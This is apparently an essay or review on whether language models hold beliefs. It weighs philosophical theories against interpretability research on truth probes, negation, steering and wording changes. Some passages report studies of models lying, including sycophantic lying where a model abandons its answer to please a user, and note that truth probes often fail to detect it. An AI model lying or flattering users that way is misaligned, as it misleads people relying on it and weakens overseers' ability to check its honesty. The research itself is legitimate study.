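Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 72 per cent, "no" 8 per cent, and evasions such as "Ask your doctor" the remaining 20 per cent. The strength is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9.

A model's answer to one question is weak evidence of what it believes, and Hofweber and colleagues note that this measure would fail for a model that could lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate lying from being mistaken, instead checks whether a model answers several related questions consistently. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

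In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them has a secret role. In the third, models predicted the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder requested 16 separate responses for every case. They asked for a probability in some prompts, a decision in others, such as whether to test the patient, and a decision with particular stakes in others.

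They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability of a yes depends on z as follows:

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability z are log(z / (1 − z)). The numbers α and β belong to the particular prompt. They describe how readily the model says yes to it and how sharply the answer depends on z. If the model behaves as though it has a degree of belief about the patient, an observer should be able to estimate z from some of the responses and predict the others.

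For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could estimate z from the answers to the probability questions and use it to predict the decisions, or estimate it from the decisions and predict the probabilities. Their predictions generally put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Describing the same stakes differently also made little difference. A rule to act above a probability of 33 per cent, a rule that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2:1 odds should all lead to the same choice. Smolin and Wilder could fit their formula to two of these framings and predict responses to the third. Their predictions were much worse for weaker models.

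Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. That doubt now looks too pessimistic for narrow decisions and for strong recent models. But z measures what a model treats as likely, which may be wrong. A model that consistently overestimated the probability of kidney disease could do just as well in this experiment, as a person with a settled false belief would.

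An interpretationist can therefore credit a model with a belief even when probes find no truth direction. Suppose a model stored facts about each subject differently, so that no single direction separated true statements from false ones. If it warned the woman about grapefruit juice, left the juice out of a meal plan for another patient on simvastatin, and explained the role of CYP3A4 to a student, an interpretationist would say that it believed the juice was dangerous.

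Conversely, suppose a second model has a clear truth direction, and a probe always classifies the grapefruit warning as true. The model warns against the juice when somebody asks about risks, but it suggests half a grapefruit when somebody on simvastatin asks for breakfast ideas, and it tells an enthusiastic juice drinker not to worry. If no steady set of beliefs and aims predicts these answers, an interpretationist will say that the model has no belief about the matter, regardless of the probe's result. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model could meet every condition on representation and still behave too haphazardly to believe anything. They consider this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs.

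They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the one that warned about the juice and the one that recommended it simply disagree. The second is that a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the answers, and the model sometimes says things it does not believe. The second reply fits the case of the enthusiastic juice drinker well, but it can be applied too easily. Wilder warns in a separate essay that any behaviour can be made to look rational by inventing strange enough beliefs and preferences. If every inconsistency counts as a lie, no evidence could show that a model lacks beliefs.

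The first reply raises the question of what has the belief. Wilder lists several candidates, including the underlying network, the network with a particular set of instructions, and the network with a whole conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs, as they measured them, changed noticeably during a stretch of reasoning, so it sometimes helps to distinguish a single running copy's beliefs from the network's.

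The classic objection to interpretationism is based on a machine that Ned Block described in 1981. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length, and it only looks up the next line. It would behave like a believer, yet it seems to have no beliefs. No such machine could exist, because there are far too many possible conversations, and language models do not work that way. But if the machine has no beliefs, then whether a system has beliefs depends partly on what happens inside it, and predicting its behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it is only evidence that it has them.

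### Whether a belief has to aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues think the purpose of an internal state also matters. People can learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed in the night, and they can look up facts in a dictionary, but the snow and the dictionary only carry this information and do not know it. Likewise, being able to get information from a language model does not show that the model believes what it says.

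A state can also represent information without being a belief. Someone who daydreams about being the head chef of a French restaurant represents herself as a chef, and nothing is wrong with the daydream if she isn't one. But if she *believes* she is the head chef when she isn't, she is mistaken, even if the belief gives her useful confidence in the kitchen. Truth is the *standard of correctness* for belief, meaning that a belief is defective simply because it is false. *Normativists* hold that this standard is part of what makes a state a belief.

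During the first stage of training, a language model's state does its job if it helps the network predict text. If a simple but false picture of how drugs work predicted the training text better than the true one, nothing would be wrong with the false picture by this standard. Tracking the truth is usually a good means of predicting text, but success at prediction remains the standard. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only this first stage of training do not generally have beliefs. They add that such models have no obligation to be coherent either, since the text they are supposed to model is full of contradictions.

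This argument may prove too much. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners leave descendants, so one could argue by the same reasoning that a false human belief is not defective if it leads to more children. A normativist could answer that selection favoured some human states because they were accurate, which made accuracy part of their function. But training may have favoured some of a network's states for the same reason.

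Hofweber and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to chatbots, because raters can reward truthfulness in a chatbot's later training. Internal states then survive because they contribute to truthful answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think this can make them beliefs. They suggest that truth could also become the standard if developers chose the original training text for its accuracy, or connected the model to a camera so that its states responded to what was in front of it.

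They also see a difficulty with ratings, because raters reward what they *think* is true. If every rater wrongly believed that grapefruit juice was safe with simvastatin, training would favour the wrong answer. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid this problem by rewarding answers that a computer has checked. Drug interactions have no such automatic check, although raters can look up the label. Teachers also reward pupils for saying what the teachers think is true, and nobody concludes that the pupils have no beliefs. It is less clear what to say about a state that formed in the first stage and hardly changed in later training. The state behind the grapefruit warning may well be one of these.

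Normativism of this kind also makes belief depend on history. Two networks could have the same weights, and so give the woman the same answer, even though the developers of one chose its training text for accuracy and the other's text was accurate by chance. By the reasoning of Hofweber and colleagues, the first network could have beliefs and the second could not, though no probe or conversation would reveal a difference. An interpretationist will find that absurd. A normativist can reply that purposes often depend on history in this way. A blunt stone that happens to be shaped like an axe isn't defective as a blunt axe is, because nobody made it to cut.

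Hernandez Flowerman argues more sweepingly that language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs if either of two kinds of theory about belief is correct. The first, which she calls mere constitutivism, accepts a norm of belief only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. On this view, "beliefs should be true" might only be a remark about what we call a belief. The second, normativism, takes the norm to be more substantial. She also identifies a third kind of theory, which denies that belief has any norm.

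Hernandez Flowerman's argument therefore applies to anyone who thinks belief has a norm, not only to normativists. It is also harder to answer by pointing to later training. Hofweber and colleagues look at what developers trained a model to do, whereas she bases her conclusion on how models are structured. Rewarding truthful answers changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so if the obstacle is in the architecture, no amount of such training will remove it. But she would then have to explain why a state that developers have selected for its accuracy still does not have truth as its standard.

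Goldstein and Levinstein discuss another doubt, based on Grace Helton's work. Helton argues that anyone who believes something is obliged to give it up given strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. It follows that a system that cannot change its mind has no beliefs. This is a problem for chatbots because their weights stay fixed while people use them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence within a conversation. If the woman pasted in an FDA notice withdrawing the grapefruit warning, the chatbot would probably change its answer, though it would return to the old one in her next conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that Helton's argument may rule out beliefs stored in the weights, but not beliefs that a model forms in its activations as it reads.

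### Sceptics and survey results

Some critics think that no such refinements are needed, because a language model only completes text. Levinstein and Herrmann's investor, who forms accurate beliefs about companies just to make money, is an answer to the simplest version of this objection. In a more interesting version, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can imitate either person. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus, which has never seen anything on land, does not understand the message, because it cannot connect the words to the world.

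Goldstein and Levinstein say they have no strong opinion about the octopus, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, just as scientists form hypotheses about particles they cannot see. A representation also doesn't always need direct contact with its object. A falling barometer represents a storm that has not yet arrived, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The objection also applies less and less to actual systems, because many now process images as well as text.

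Another sceptical explanation, that models have simply memorised their answers, does not hold in general. It is probably close to the truth for the grapefruit warning, which appears in many documents. But every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and when researchers trained a version of Othello-GPT without any games that began with one of those moves, it played games with that opening just as well as the others. Memorising something also does not prevent anyone from believing it, since pharmacy students believe the drug warnings they memorise.

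Deflationists think it is a mistake to explain what language models do in terms of mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest form of the opposite view. It accepts that a model may have nothing like a human mind, and treats consciousness as far more demanding than belief. But it argues that if belief requires no more than many philosophers think, calling some of a model's states beliefs is sometimes justified. Those who would rather not decide can use David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" for states that function like beliefs, whether or not they really are beliefs.

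Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes like this one to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so better experiments alone may not end them. Fierro and colleagues measured part of the disagreement in 2024. They surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. They asked whether language models know things, and whether they could in theory:

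| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The remaining respondents were undecided or gave no clear answer. Models have improved greatly since then, so the answers about what they know "now" may be out of date. The answers about what is possible in theory should be less dated, and only a third of the philosophers answered no to that question.

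The survey asked about knowledge, which most philosophers think requires more than belief, so someone who answered "no" may still think that models have beliefs. The two groups also disagreed about what knowledge is. About half the computer scientists agreed that a true belief is enough, and about half the philosophers disagreed. The philosophers' favourite definition, with 62 per cent in favour, was that knowledge is true belief arising from intellectual virtue. For a language model, Fierro and colleagues interpret this as believing something only because the model aims at the truth. Someone who accepts that definition could agree that the chatbot believes its grapefruit warning but deny that it knows the warning is true, if its training rewarded it for pleasing users as well as for being right.

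## What probes of language models have found

Researchers have trained many probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. When the statements are simple facts in ordinary wording, the best probes separate true from false almost perfectly. They do much worse when checking a statement takes several steps, and some fail when a sentence contains the word "not". The implications for belief depend on whether these failures come from the probes or from the models.

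### How researchers score a probe

A linear probe gives each activation a score, z, which many researchers then convert into a number between 0 and 1:

z = w · (h − μ)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

As before, h is the activation and w is the list of weights, while μ is the average activation over all the training statements. A z of 0 gives a p of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12. p is only the probe's estimate, not a measure of how strongly the model believes the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't classify the statement.

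The usual score for a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if a probe gives three true statements scores of 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and three false ones scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −1.2, only one of the nine possible pairs is in the wrong order (0.3 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means that the probe is systematically reversed.

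AUROC does not depend on where the researcher draws the line between "true" and "false". If a probe gave every true statement a score of 0.9 and every false one 0.8, its AUROC would be 1, even though a cutoff of 0.5 would classify every statement as true. Some researchers therefore report accuracy instead, the proportion of statements the probe classifies correctly.

A good score may also mean little if the wording of the statements gives the answer away. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the whole input. The probe has then recovered

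(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

of what there was to find. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, a score of 0.6 recovers only a quarter. With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, the same score recovers five sixths. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies in this way, including one on truth. Some of their claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

### The first probes and the word "not"

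Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the activations of Meta's open model OPT-6.7b. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. To make sure the classifier was not just learning about one subject, they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth. It did well, and they took this as evidence that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is true.

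A classifier like this needs statements that somebody has already labelled, so it may pick up the labeller's mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to do without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a probe that treated the two consistently. If p₁ is the probe's output for the statement and p₂ its output for the negation, training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

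(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. It also pushes the probe towards certainty, because outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 get a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 get only 0.0001. The method could therefore at best show which statements a model accepts, not how confident it is in them. Burns and colleagues often got more than 80 per cent accuracy, but they got 62.1 per cent on GPT-J, the only model they tested of the type that chatbots use.

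Levinstein and Herrmann tried both methods on LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta. Following Azaria and Mitchell, they trained classifiers on labelled statements, which got between 69 and 97 per cent right on subjects outside their training. Then they negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Classifiers that had scored 81 to 83 per cent on scientific facts got only 37 to 41 per cent on the negations, worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

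The method without labels did no better, with 50 to 57 per cent. At the model's last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average output of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04, although about half of each group were true. It had learned to detect the word "not", which made the penalty very small because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations of the two groups to have the same average and spread. Levinstein and Herrmann also rescaled the activations, but this didn't prevent the problem on their sentences.

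Better rescaling might solve that problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency alone could never identify truth. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed, is always 1. A probe that detected whether statements are both true and commonly believed would therefore satisfy the first term of the penalty just as well as a probe that detected truth.

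### Separating truth from negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negations. They proposed that truth affects activations along two directions at once. One, G, points from false to true for every statement. The other, P, points from false to true for statements without a negation, but from true to false for statements with one. In their model, the activation for a statement is approximately

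h ≈ μ + tG + tnP,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.

For plain statements, this comes to μ + t(G + P), so a probe trained only on them will find the direction G + P. For negated statements it comes to μ + t(G − P). If the probe is applied to a negated statement, its score, after subtracting μ, is

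t(G + P) · (G − P) = t(|G|² − |P|²),

where |G| and |P| are the lengths of the two directions. If G is longer, the score has the right sign and the probe works on negations it has never encountered. If P is longer, the sign is wrong and the probe calls true negations false. So a probe can do worse than guessing even though the activations contain everything it needs.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, holding out one topic at a time for testing. G classified both plain and negated statements accurately, while P was accurate on plain statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. G also worked for sentences joined by "and" or "or", which were not in its training data. The same two directions appeared in Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's LLaMA 2 13B. A classifier built on both directions labelled 94 per cent of simple statements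 correctly.

However, they looked at only one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, published in April 2026, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi trained probes at every layer of four models from Meta and Google with 2 to 9 billion weights. Their main example was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers, it worked well on both kinds of statement.

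The formula explains this pattern. At layer 7, where the probe was reversed, P accounted for nearly four times as much of the truth-related variation as G. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had examined, each direction accounted for about a third. By layer 16, G accounted for more than P, whose share then shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes one stage of the model's processing, and that truth later becomes largely separate from negation. They think probes in the early layers may be picking up surface features of the sentence. A researcher who tested only plain sentences at layer 7 would see an almost perfect score, even though the probe was mostly reading something other than truth.

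This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their classifiers failed in the last eight layers of a 60-layer model, well past the middle. Levinstein and Herrmann also used an older model, more varied sentences and a more flexible kind of classifier, any of which might explain the failure. There is better evidence that the problem lay in the classifiers. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of the same kind on negated sentences, and it separated true ones from false ones about as well as on plain sentences. The activations therefore contained the information, but classifiers trained almost entirely on plain sentences had missed it.

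### Statements that take several steps to check

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement:

| What checking takes | Example | Do true and false separate? |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfectly, from early layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Almost perfectly, by the middle layers |
| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Almost perfectly, by the middle layers |
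| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Partly (AUROC 0.82) |
| One sum | 37 + 15 = 52 | Well, but only in later layers |
| Three sums | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Weakly |

A model can check the sentence about Paris and Marseille without counting, since it only has to check whether both cities are in France. Poulis and colleagues suspected that the model was using this shortcut, so they tried lists of three, four and five cities. The probes' scores fell with three cities and changed little with longer lists. The difficulty therefore seems to be counting, rather than sentence length or ignorance of the cities.

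Probes also transferred poorly from easy statements to hard ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than guessing, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

These results seem to count against the idea that a model has one truth-tracking state for everything, but some of the failures may have occurred because the model could not work out the answer. Most people who glance at (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 have no opinion about it until they have done the sum. The model had only one pass through its layers, without the chance to write down intermediate results as chatbots often do with harder problems. If it never worked out the answer, there was no judgement for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes' results with the models'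 own answers, so we can't tell how many of the failures this would explain. It can't explain the score of 0.57, because the probe trained on lists of five showed that the activations contained more information than that score reflected. Poulis and colleagues also acknowledge that the information might be present in a form a linear probe can't read, or at words other than the last.

### Statements the model has no view about

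A probe that outputs only "true" or "false" cannot register a lack of opinion. If somebody asked the woman whether Alostat treats candigemia, she would neither believe nor disbelieve that it does, because both are invented and she has never heard of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on thousands of statements about invented things, along with true and false statements. One of their three sets of statements is about what drugs treat, so it is unusually close to the grapefruit question. The other two are about the locations of cities and the meanings of words.

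Even with an added option to abstain when neither "true" nor "false" clearly stood out, the ordinary probes often confidently classified the invented statements as one or the other. They also confidently classified unfinished sentences, after words such as "the city of", before the sentences said anything that could be true or false. Such a probe would indicate a belief where the model probably had none.

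Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe from three detectors, one each for "true", "false" and "neither". It uses every word in the statement, rather than just the full stop as most researchers do, because the relevant information may appear earlier. This probe did better than the others on the subjects it had trained on and transferred better to new ones. They also compared the directions used by the "true" and "false" detectors, which would lie on a single line if falsity were simply the opposite of truth. The directions were close to unrelated, scoring 1.93 on a scale where 1 means a single line and 2 means unrelated.

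It makes sense for a believer to have separate states for accepting, rejecting and having no view. But the "neither" detector might be responding to strange names instead of a lack of opinion, because every "neither" statement contained made-up words. A detector of unfamiliar words would do well on them too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that the invented statements need further checking, and suggest using facts that emerged only after a model's training. Another good test would be a statement about two well-known drugs that nobody has tested together, because the names would be familiar but the model would have no grounds for an opinion.

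### Changing the wording

A person who believes that simvastatin and grapefruit juice don't mix will still believe it after reading the same warning full of typos. Haller and colleagues tested whether the separation between true and false statements inside language models survives changes like this, using ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish.

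They measured how unusual each version was by its *perplexity*, the exponential of the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave each token of the sentence given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. A sentence unlike anything in the training text usually has a high perplexity.

On the original statements in one dataset, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the statements' perplexity rose, and the same happened with other datasets and almost every model. It fell just as fast for questions the model had answered correctly in a standard test. Translating the statements lowered the AUROC more than their perplexity would predict. The AUROC fell less for some subjects, such as sociology and marketing, than for others, such as history, but the amount of relevant training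 text did not seem to explain the difference.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered sentences before testing them there. This makes their result more serious than an ordinary failure to transfer, because it suggests that the activations for true and false sentences had become harder to separate. Failures to transfer can involve even larger drops. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions like the ones used to find it, but only 0.52 to 0.59 when the questions were reworded. This drop might only mean that the direction was a poor choice, since nobody looked for a new one in the reworded questions.

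The alterations in Haller and colleagues' experiments are mostly artificial, as they acknowledge, and few users write in Yoda's word order. But people do make typing errors, and many ask about their medicines in French or Spanish. If a model's separation of true from false depended heavily on the exact wording, it would be hard to say that the model had a belief about a medicine rather than just a reaction to a particular sentence.

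### One truth direction or several

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) finds that, even within ordinary English prose, the truth directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, and uses this to explain why probes trained on one task often fail on another. This could mean that models have many unrelated truth-tracking states and no general one.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. They trained probes, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, on five kinds of statement: true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), factual, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical ("I told the jury the correct information"). The probes were nearly perfect on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four.

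Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did much worse at detecting *sycophantic lying*, in which a model gives up its own answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions. Then they asked again, adding the answer the user favoured and a biography of the user, such as someone with a doctorate in mathematics. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 at distinguishing cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own. A probe trained on ordinary facts might therefore not detect the same kind of lie in a chatbot that abandons the grapefruit warning because the user says she is a pharmacist and thinks the juice is fine.

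The probes also scored about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this test, because the user expected false ones. The score fits neither a probe that tracks whether statements are true, which would have scored close to 0, nor one that tracks whether the model is doing what the user expects, which would have scored close to 1.

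A single probe trained on all these cases did well on every one. So there is at least one general direction, even though probes trained on one case may not find it. Ying and colleagues then removed several general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. This yielded further directions that worked for one kind of statement and were close to chance on the rest. They conclude that both general and specialised truth directions exist.

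Ying and colleagues also explain why directions can look unrelated when they aren't. Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. But activations hardly vary in most of their thousands of dimensions. If activations had three numbers and only the first ever changed, probes with weights (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) would rank every statement in the same order, even though the cosine between them is 1/101, or about 0.01. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting each dimension by how much the activations vary along it. Their measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth differently for each task.

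*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe may fail because of the examples it was trained on. If the true answer always matches the answer the model has been told to give, the examples don't determine which of the two the probe learns to detect. The probe may then fail when the answers differ, although another probe, trained on examples where they differ, can still recover the truth from the same model.

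It is less clear that a direction covering all five of Ying and colleagues' categories represents truth. Frodo never carried anything to Mordor, and people who know the story is fiction don't believe he did. The ethical examples were labelled by whether the behaviour was acceptable, not by whether it had happened. A state that responded to what is right to say in a given context would work for all five categories, but a believer needs a state that distinguishes what happened in the novel from what happened in the world.

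### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity

The evidence of accuracy is good for simple, well-known facts. The grapefruit warning, a short statement that appears in many documents, is close to the best case. But a probe can be accurate even if the model's own view is not. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about which stocks will rise. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything he says, but those forecasts are not his opinions. A probe trained on labels could do the same with a model. Methods that use no labels are less exposed to this problem, but so far they have been less reliable.

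The evidence for coherence is stronger than it was in 2023. In the middle and later layers of the models that Poulis and colleagues examined, a probe trained on plain statements also works on their negations, and Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction extends to statements joined by "and" or "or". Separate directions for truth and falsity don't threaten coherence, provided that a model doesn't accept both a statement and its negation. But handling "not", "and" and "or" is a very simple test. A person who believes that grapefruit juice blocks CYP3A4, and that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, should also expect the juice to raise the level of simvastatin in the blood. Passing the simpler test gives little reason to think that a model's states fit together in this way.

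The evidence for uniformity is the most mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, which is impressive for such different subjects. But probes often fail when the task gets harder, the wording changes or the user applies pressure, and just asking the model whether a statement is correct can change the direction. The general direction that Ying and colleagues found only partly helps, because a probe that needs training on every kind of case to work on them all may still fail on a new kind. They warn that new forms of deception may escape even broadly trained probes.

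Most of these experiments used small models whose weights are public, because outsiders can't read the activations of the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The largest had 70 billion weights, and many had fewer than 10 billion. The leading chatbots are far more capable, but their truth directions may not be clearer. In Haller and colleagues' experiments, unfamiliar wording degraded the largest model's activations most. Yet when they asked models whether statements were true, unfamiliar wording affected the larger ones' answers slightly less.

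## Whether the truth-tracking state governs what the model says

A probe can find information about truth that a model never uses. Each layer applies its own weights to the activations it receives, and some of the information in those activations may have no effect on the result. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe that reads the second number will sort the statements perfectly. But if every later layer multiplies that number by zero, the model will produce the same text whatever its value.

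The case of the woman who asks about simvastatin therefore has two versions. In both, the chatbot tells her to avoid grapefruit juice, and a probe finds an internal state that marks the interaction as real. In the first version, that state produces the answer because later layers use it to make "avoid" more probable. If it had marked the interaction as unreal, the chatbot would have told her that the juice was fine. In the second, the answer has a different cause, such as a tendency to advise caution whenever somebody mentions a drug and a food together. The state and the answer agree only because the training text supported both.

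Under the use condition, the state counts as a belief only if it produces the answer. A chatbot that answers out of habit may contain an excellent record of drug interactions and never draw on it. The woman can't tell which kind of chatbot she has, but a researcher with access to the activations has more to go on:

| What the researcher does | If the state produces the answer | If a habit of caution produces it |
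|---|---|---|
| Applies a probe to the warning | The probe classifies it as true | The probe classifies it as true |
| Asks about simvastatin | The chatbot warns against the juice | The chatbot warns against the juice |
| Shifts the state to "false" and asks again | The warning disappears | The warning remains |
| Asks about pravastatin, for which the state marks no interaction | The chatbot gives no warning | The chatbot warns against the juice |

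Real models may fall between these versions. The state and the habit could each be strong enough to produce the warning alone, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. This is quite likely for a warning that appears so often in the training text. Shifting the state would then leave the answer unchanged, because the habit would still produce the warning. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the state plays no part in producing it.

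### Pushing activations along a truth direction

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted a small group of activations along a truth direction, and the models then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Around the same time, Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted activations while a model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test designed to invite popular misconceptions, and its answers became more truthful. Both teams used models that are now years out of date, but they showed that changing activations along a truth direction can change what a model says.

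Pushing a model's activations along a direction can change what the model says, but this does not prove that the model normally relies on that direction. The push may work through a process the model does not ordinarily use.

A push can change more than the researcher intended. In the earlier example of an activation with two numbers, suppose the first records how strongly a question calls for caution. The model uses only this number, and the log-odds of the chatbot saying "avoid" are twice its value. If most of the true statements in the researcher's training set are warnings, her probe may give both numbers a weight of 1. For the grapefruit warning, the activation is (1, 1), so the log-odds of "avoid" are 2 and its probability is 88 per cent. When the researcher pushes the activation along her truth direction to (−1, −1), the log-odds fall to −2 and the probability to 12 per cent. Her push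 reverses the answer even though the model doesn't use the number that records truth.

The size of the push also matters, because too large a push can produce activations that never occur when the model processes ordinary text, and the model's behaviour is then a poor guide to how it normally works. Schouten and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, limited their push to the average distance between true and false statements. They also asked whether pushing a premise towards "false" affects what follows from it, as it should if the model uses its evaluation of one statement when it evaluates another. For example, pushing "Grapefruit juice blocks CYP3A4" towards "false" should make the model rate "Grapefruit juice raises simvastatin levels" as less likely to be true.

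They found this pattern in Llama 2 13B. After they pushed the premises towards "false", their probes gave lower probabilities to statements that followed from the premises and higher ones to statements that the premises contradicted. The largest change was about ten percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that models use truth directions in something like inference. But they measured the effect using the same direction they had pushed along, not the text the model wrote. A state could influence other states this way and still have little influence on the answer.

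The experiment also gave a reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of how much the model uses the direction the probe finds. Schouten and colleagues found that pushing along the direction from logistic regression, a standard way of training classifiers, had a smaller effect than pushing along the directions from two other methods, even though logistic regression gave the most accurate probes in the smaller Llama 2 7B.

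A forum post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, recommends testing a direction by using it to classify, pushing along it, and removing it. The post is about directions for utility, roughly how desirable a situation is, but the advice also applies to truth directions. Removal comes closest to testing whether a model normally relies on the direction. If a researcher deletes the information along a truth direction and the chatbot starts recommending grapefruit juice to people on simvastatin, it was using something along that direction. If the chatbot still warns them against the juice, the warning may have another cause, or the direction may be one of several causes that are each sufficient to produce it.

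### Whether activations hold more than the answers reveal

If a model contained a great deal of information about truth that it didn't use, a probe should be able to answer questions better than the model can. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported exactly this. They took fifty multiple-choice questions and recorded a model's activation for each question followed by each possible answer. For every question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and they averaged these differences to get a direction, d. They could then score any answer to a new question by calculating

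s = d · h,

where h is the activation for the question and that answer, scaled to a standard length. The answer with the highest score was the direction's choice. On a set of school science questions, the direction found in Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose correctly 80 per cent of the time. The model's own output was right only 48 per cent of the time.

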